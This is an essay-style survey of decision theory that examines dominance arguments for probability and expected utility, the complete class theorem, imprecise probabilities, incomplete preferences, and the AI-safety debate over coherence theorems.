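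Suppose a forecaster publishes one number for Ann's chance of winning an election and another for Bob's, and the penalty is the sum of the squared errors. Publishing 0.8 for Ann and 0 for Bob gives a penalty of 0.2² + 0² = 0.04 if Ann wins and 0.8² + 1² = 1.64 if Bob wins. The numbers don't add up to 1, and raising both by 0.1 fixes that. With the new forecast of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 if Ann wins and 1.62 if Bob wins, so the new forecast dominates the old one. This is an example of a general argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because otherwise some other forecast does better whatever happens.

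Now suppose the voters read the forecast. If it gives Ann 0.85 or more, her supporters stay home and Bob wins. Otherwise Ann wins. The old forecast then gets a penalty of 0.04, and the new one gets 1.62. Every forecast whose numbers add up to 1 does worse than the old one. If Ann's number p is below 0.85, the penalty is 2(1 − p)², which is more than 0.045. If p is 0.85 or above, the penalty is 2p², which is at least 1.445.

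The dominance calculation was correct, but it compared the two forecasts as if the winner were fixed, when the forecast could affect who won. Pareto arguments for probabilities therefore apply only to things that the forecast doesn't influence, such as tomorrow's weather. The complete class theorem has the same limit because its proof compares policies within one environment at a time.

One can try to restore independence by making each column describe how the world would respond to every choice, so that no choice can affect which column describes the actual world. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the columns might include these three.

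| Choice | B is full only for one-boxers | B is full for everyone | B is empty for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neither choice dominates here. One-boxing gains $999,000 in the first column and loses $1,000 in each of the others, so it has the higher average if the first column has a weight above 0.001. Causal theorists would object that box B is already either full or empty when the agent chooses, so the first column should be split in two. Two-boxing brings $1,000 more in each half, so it dominates again.

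## What undominated behaviour shows about an agent, 2013 to 2026

In Newcomb's problem, splitting one column of the payoff table in two changed which choice came out ahead. The choice of columns also matters when people use the Pareto test to infer how an agent reasons. According to the complete class theorem, an agent whose policy is undominated acts more or less as if it had a prior and maximised expected value. Some people conclude that a rational agent should reason this way, or that a capable one will. Critics reply that we may learn very little about how an agent decides from a prior that fits its behaviour.

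### Helping instead of exploiting

Two other well-known arguments for probability and expected utility are also based on avoidable losses. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ann thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely, and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if she is right about either. A bookmaker can sell her both bets for $1.20 and will owe her $1. A *money pump* exploits circular preferences. Somebody who prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to strawberry might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original flavour and less money.

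*Complete Class* grants that both arguments can be useful in practice but finds them unsatisfactory as foundations. The arguments treat belief as willingness to bet and preference as willingness to pay. Ann may never meet such a bookmaker, and she can always decline to bet, so it is unclear why a hypothetical loss should change how she makes her real decisions.

The complete class theorem can be used to show that an agent is irrational without involving a bookmaker. If an agent has chosen policy A from the table of four, an adviser can point out that tossing a coin between B and C has a higher expected value in both environments. This improves the decision the agent already faces, measured in payoffs it already cares about. Demski says the theorem lets one point out irrationality by helping the agent, whereas the older arguments rely on exploiting the agent.

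This is a real advantage, although there may be help that an agent should refuse. One example, from the discussion below Demski's essay, is bargaining, where somebody might turn down an unfair deal that would benefit both sides to avoid encouraging more unfair offers. An agent whose policy is already undominated also gains nothing from the adviser, and the theorem gives it no reason to start calculating with probabilities.

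### Describing states more finely

The theorem assumes *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities of observations in a given state, such as the chance that a thermometer reads one degree when the true temperature is zero. An argument for using probabilities shouldn't assume them, so Demski removes the likelihoods by describing the states more finely. For example, the state in which the temperature is zero is split according to whether the thermometer reads zero or one. Each state then determines what the agent will observe, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. Demski calls this an extremely easy modification that does not limit what the theorem can express.

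It does, however, change which rules are dominated. Suppose an urn contains either 80% red balls or 80% blue balls, and somebody draws one ball and then bets on which colour is in the majority. The sensible rule is to bet on the colour drawn, and the perverse rule is to bet on the other. If there are two states, one for each kind of urn, the sensible rule dominates because it is right 80% of the time in both states, while the perverse rule is right only 20% of the time.

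The next table describes the states by urn and ball. A winning bet scores 1.

| Rule | Red urn, red ball | Red urn, blue ball | Blue urn, red ball | Blue urn, blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the colour drawn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet on the other colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always bet on red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bet on blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Now no rule dominates any other. Each wins in two of the four states, so all four are Bayes-optimal for a prior that weights the states equally. For a prior with weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which also gives every state positive probability, only the perverse rule is optimal, with an expected score of 0.8.

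Nobody who knew what was in the urns would hold the second prior, since it implies that a mostly red urn yields a blue ball 80% of the time. To exclude it, we have to make the weights match the known proportions, so that drawing a red ball from a mostly red urn gets four times the weight of drawing a blue ball from it. The sensible rule then scores 0.8 again, however likely each urn is. But this requirement brings back the likelihoods that the finer states were meant to remove.

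The same thing happens in other problems. If every combination of state and observation counts as a separate state, a rule's results after one observation have nothing to do with its results after another. A rule then fails only if, after some observation, it takes an action that would be a bad choice whatever the original state was. Evidence would matter only when it ruled out a state completely, so Wald's experimenter could no longer reject the median in favour of the average.

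A commenter in an earlier online discussion of the theorem had noticed this problem and showed how to construct, for any policy, a prior that makes the policy optimal for an agent in AIXI's position. Under this prior, the world ends after step N with probability 2^−N, and when it ends, the agent gets a reward only if its last action was the one the policy prescribes.

The recipe works because any history the agent reaches might be the last, so every departure from the policy lowers expected reward. It is weaker than Leike and Hutter's results in one respect, since its prior gives no weight to worlds with other rewards and so lacks full support. The commenter concluded that the theorem isn't very interesting unless there are few possible worlds. But its interest depends less on the number of worlds than on whether their description specifies how evidence is related to the truth. The perverse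 urn rule passes with only four worlds, while the class of two-armed bandits is infinite and still excludes the perverse bandit policy.

Demski also wants to avoid assuming known probabilities when the agent randomises, and so includes the coin tosses in the states. This weakens the advice to the agent that chose A, because the mixture of B and C no longer dominates A. In each environment, the mixture yields 10 after one side of the coin but only 1 after the other, while A always yields 2. To call the mixture better, we need a view about how a chance of 10 compares with a certain 2. Demski sketches a way to supply one using a theorem by Marcus Pivato about *separable* preferences, in which the ranking of results in some states doesn't depend on the results in others. This adds separability as a premise, though a plausible one.

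### A prior found afterwards

One reader objected that the theorem shows how to rationalise a choice, not how anyone arrived at it. The reader's example was Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the outcome with the highest product of their gains. That outcome also maximises some weighted sum of the gains, but the bargain determines the weights. Demski basically agreed, and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy might suggest.

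The same can happen with environments. Suppose an agent has six hours to prepare and doesn't know which of two environments it will face. Each hour spent preparing for environment 1 is worth 1 if the agent faces environment 1, and each hour spent preparing for environment 2 is worth 2 if it faces environment 2. An agent that always splits its time evenly, as Nash bargaining would recommend here, gets 3 in environment 1 or 6 in environment 2. This policy is undominated, and Bayes-optimal if environment 1 has a weight of 2/3.

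Now suppose that an hour spent on environment 2 is worth 4. The even split then earns 3 in environment 1 or 12 in environment 2, and it is Bayes-optimal only if environment 1 has a weight of 4/5. The weight changed because the payoffs did, not because environment 1 became more likely, so it would be odd to call it the agent's belief.

This objection is weaker if the agent faces both tasks in the same environment and its payoffs add up. Splitting the time evenly in both tasks earns a total of 6 in environment 1 and 18 in environment 2. Spending the first task's hours on environment 1 and the second task's hours on environment 2 earns 6 and 24, which dominates the even split. An agent that is undominated across many tasks therefore has to act as if it used the same weights in all of them, which makes the weights look more like a belief. But they can still be any weights, and the agent may have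 reached its choices by imitation or habit.

### Winning and imprecise probabilities

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) develop this into a general argument against choosing standards of rationality by how well they perform. They say that arguments about dominated strategies show that something is wrong with an agent that cannot be described as a Bayesian, but not that the agent should write down probabilities and maximise expected value. The prior that fits an agent's behaviour may also be unrelated to the beliefs it would endorse.

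The main example is an agent with *imprecise probabilities*, which has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Its probabilities for rain, for instance, might range from 30% to 70%. A common rule for such agents, *maximality*, permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose a bet that pays $100 if it rains costs $60. Its expected profit ranges from −$30 to $10, so the agent may accept or decline it. The same is true of a $60 bet that pays $100 if it stays dry. But if the agent accepts both, it pays $120 and gets back $100 whatever the weather.

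*Dynamic Strong Maximality* prevents this sure loss. The agent considers whole plans and rules out any that was worse than another available plan from its earlier point of view. Buying both bets is $20 worse than buying neither, whether or not it rains, so an agent that has bought the first must refuse the second. At the outset, the agent can still choose to buy either bet alone or neither, and it never has to settle on a probability of rain.

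An observer could still attribute a probability to the agent. If the agent buys only the bet on rain, it behaves like somebody who thinks rain is more than 60% likely. One commenter argued that the fitted probability must at least lie within the agent's own range, because the agent might have to bet on any question, and only bets at those odds would fit the pattern. The reply was that such a number only describes behaviour, and the agent need not regard it as a reasonable belief.

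The defence of the essay also conceded that the agent has to take its earlier point of view into account. If the agent reassessed its options from scratch after buying the first bet, maximality would allow it to buy the second.

A different objection concerns how the agent chooses among the permitted options. Suppose X is better than Y, the agent can't compare either with Z, and a secondary rule, such as a preference for honesty, ranks Y first, Z second and X last. If only Y and Z are available, the agent picks Y. If X is also available, the agent rules out Y because X is better, then picks Z over X. Adding an option that the agent rejects has therefore changed its choice. Neither choice is dominated, so forbidding this odd-looking pattern requires another principle.

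A more hopeful argument in the comments is that comparing plans can rule out more than comparing single actions does. Suppose a donor can't tell whether a charity does good or harm, and would accept any estimate from −1 to 1 for the value of each dollar given. A free report is equally likely to raise the estimate by 0.1 or lower it by 0.1. The donor could plan to give $1,000 regardless, or to give $2,000 after a favourable report and nothing after an unfavourable one. The expected donation is $1,000 either way, but the second plan's expected value is 100 higher for every estimate in the range, so the first is ruled out.

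This is correct, but it depends on knowing the chance that the report will be favourable. If that chance could be anything from 40% to 60%, the expected donation under the second plan would be between $800 and $1,200, and the plans might no longer be comparable. Even in the original case, the donor may ignore the charity, because the better plan is worth anywhere from −900 to 1,100.

Clifton and DiGiovanni find that other meanings of "winning" are no more decisive. Long-run guarantees are little help when mistakes can be permanent. A method's past success is a reason to trust it only if the same causes are at work in the new case, and judging whether they are requires beliefs about causes. They conclude that people also need principles such as Occam's razor, which people accept because they find them compelling and not because of a record of success.

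One commenter knew of no one who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine what to do. That seems fair, but researchers concerned about advanced AI had often made a different strong claim about them.

### Agents that cannot compare everything

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies. They have inferred from these that sufficiently advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists.

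Thornley examined the results usually cited to show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four conditions, but their theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent can rank all possible results in each state.

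Thornley's main doubt is about *completeness*, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent that violates it has a *preferential gap*. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, so if the dollar makes no difference, she has a gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that this is one of three versions of the same test, and works out the conditions under which the test reveals incompleteness. It also finds that the test need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

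Such preferences don't fit any utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* describes someone with no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, who nevertheless prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If having no preference meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, and the person couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The standard argument that gaps are irrational uses three options. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but can't compare B with either. It can keep A, or give it up for a choice between B and A−. Giving up A goes against none of its preferences, because it might get B. Choosing A− over B also goes against none of them. Yet an agent that does both ends up with A− when it could have had A.

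Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, it must take B. If the agent can foresee its later choices and its strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the policy ruled out B′ because it was worse than a rejected option A′, and left only C′, even though the agent preferred B′ to C′. By transitivity, C′ would also be worse than A′. Every remaining option would then be worse than A′, and an agent with foresight would never have given up A′.

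In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson objects to Thornley that an agent choosing between B and A− has no reason to exclude A−, because A is no longer available and no remaining option is better than A−. This objection relies on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Gustafsson adds that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify Thornley's policy, since an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

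Separability is attractive in some cases. People who sit through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket would do better to ignore the past. But if complete preferences and Thornley's policy both prevent the loss, the loss can't show that preferences must be complete. The Pareto test can't settle this either, because it compares whole policies, and any policy that ends with A or B passes in this example, even if it takes account of the past.

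Another critic thought that Thornley was attacking a loose summary. The critic said that all theorems have assumptions and that short descriptions in plain English leave some of them out. Thornley accepted that the claim becomes true if one adds that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and the critic accepted that completeness is open to doubt. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how serious the omission had been. It seems serious if the conclusion is that every capable agent will maximise expected utility, since that conclusion depends largely on the missing assumption.

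John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that preferential gaps lead agents to choose dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disagrees, and proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality to show how agents can avoid them. The proposal builds on a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option exactly as good as one already removed. Under this rule, even an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice can end up with a dominated result. The dynamic version prevents this. It also prevents dominated results for an agent that keeps making new plans, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

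This rule might seem to complete the agent's preferences in effect. The 2023 article likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it was free to choose the water. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that this moves the problem to the first step, when the agent picks its plan.

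If a mule walks to hay rather than water once, a complete ranking can describe that choice, just as a prior can describe an undominated policy. But the ranking may not predict what the mule will do next. If it later goes to the water, no strict preference between the two explains both choices. Indifference would explain them, but it would also imply, wrongly, that adding a handful of hay would always make the mule choose the hay.

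Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause a problem for the Pareto test. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. If the left box contains the egg, the agent can't compare egg plus dollar with the album. If it contains the album, the agent can't compare album plus dollar with the egg. So the left box isn't better in either state, although both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album and the left one also has a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must prefer the left box. That seems right, but the argument depends on the coin's probabilities, which the Pareto test ignores because it compares the boxes one state at a time.

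*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) raises a more basic difficulty for money-pump arguments, which need the same outcome to appear at several points in a sequence of choices. An outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and that may include how it got there. For an agent that minds being foolish, being given A− is different from being left with A− after foolishly giving up A. The essay suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, then looking for the simplest general rule that passes. According to the essay, this rule is plausibly expected utility maximisation, but the argument for choosing it relies on simplicity rather than dominance.

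### Agents that would choose themselves

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) offers a theorem with two premises about how an agent behaves. The theorem doesn't rely on money pumps, because paying to end up back at the start isn't always a mistake. A traveller, for example, may be happy to pay for a round trip through three cities. The paper also objects that the complete class theorem assumes a utility function from the outset.

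The agent faces *scenarios*, each an ordered list of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and chooses one lottery from the list or randomises among them. The first premise, called "consequentialism", is that the list alone determines the agent's probability of choosing each lottery. Some very silly rules satisfy this premise, such as always taking the first lottery on the list or picking the one whose expected payoff is closest to 12.

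The second premise, *reflective stability*, concerns a retiring leader who must appoint a successor. The successor will face a scenario drawn at random, with known probabilities that don't depend on who is appointed. If one of the candidates would produce the same results as the leader would in every scenario, the leader's choice must give each result the same overall probability as appointing that candidate would.

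The agent that likes payoffs close to 12 fails this requirement. Suppose the successor is equally likely to face a choice between 10 and 20 or between 10 and 15. The leader would take 10 in either case, so a like-minded successor would get 10. A rival who took 10 from the first pair and 15 from the second would average 12.5, which is closer to 12, so the leader appoints the rival.

An agent that always takes the first lottery also fails, because it appoints whichever candidate is listed first. It would fail even if it used this rule only to choose between two outcomes, A and B, that it couldn't compare. Suppose its successor is equally likely to see the list "A, B" or the list "B, A". A successor that followed the same rule would have an even chance of taking A or B. If the rival candidate would always take A, the agent could appoint the like-minded successor only by choosing the even gamble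 over a certain A.

Now suppose we replace the list "B, A" with one on which every option is A. A like-minded successor would get A in both scenarios, while a rival who took B whenever possible would produce the even gamble. The leader faces the same two lotteries as before, and we can put them in the same order, but to be stable it must now choose the certain A. By the first premise, it can't choose differently from identical lists, so it can't be stable.

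The general proof extends this argument to every direction from the lottery the leader chose to another available one. It shows that no such direction in one scenario can be the reverse of a direction in another. The directions also form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates them from their reverses, much as one separates two convex sets in the complete class proof. The slope of the hyperplane gives each outcome a utility, and the leader always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility. If several tie, a second set of utilities is used to break the tie, then a third if necessary, and so on. Conversely, every agent that chooses this way is reflectively stable.

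Neither premise follows from being undominated. Always pressing left passes the Pareto test in the class of all computable environments, but the corresponding habit of taking the first option fails here. Thornley's agent doesn't satisfy the first premise, because it needs to remember that it turned down A, and A isn't on the list when it chooses between B and A−. The theorem therefore excludes such an agent at the start, for much the same reason that Gustafsson does, without showing that it would go wrong.

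The first premise also leaves out agents that value an action for its own sake. A critic gave the example of somebody who wants to climb a mountain, not just be at the top. A defender of the theorem replied that the climb is better treated as an outcome, since whether a given leg movement takes anybody up a mountain depends on the situation. But the defender conceded that the theorem no longer applies if actions themselves have to count as part of the outcomes.

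Reflective stability is a strong requirement too. It must hold for every set of candidates and scenarios, and the scenarios can't depend on who is appointed. A leader who expected blackmail might reasonably prefer a more stubborn successor, but the setup excludes blackmailers who respond to the appointment. The 2026 essay acknowledges that people rarely choose their own successors. It tentatively suggests that something similar applies to thinking, because forming a plan is a little like choosing the agent one will be later, but it doesn't prove this.

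The economist Peter Hammond had already argued for expected utility from a premise about consequences in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), using decision trees that contain choices, chance events and uncertain states. In the 2026 theorem, all the probabilities are known, so it yields utilities but no prior. The complete class theorem instead starts with the payoffs and yields a prior.

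The 2026 theorem also applies whatever the agent's utilities are. AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to minimise expected reward, is maximising expected utility, with utility equal to minus the reward. If it broke ties in the required way, it would be reflectively stable, because it would appoint a successor with the same goal.
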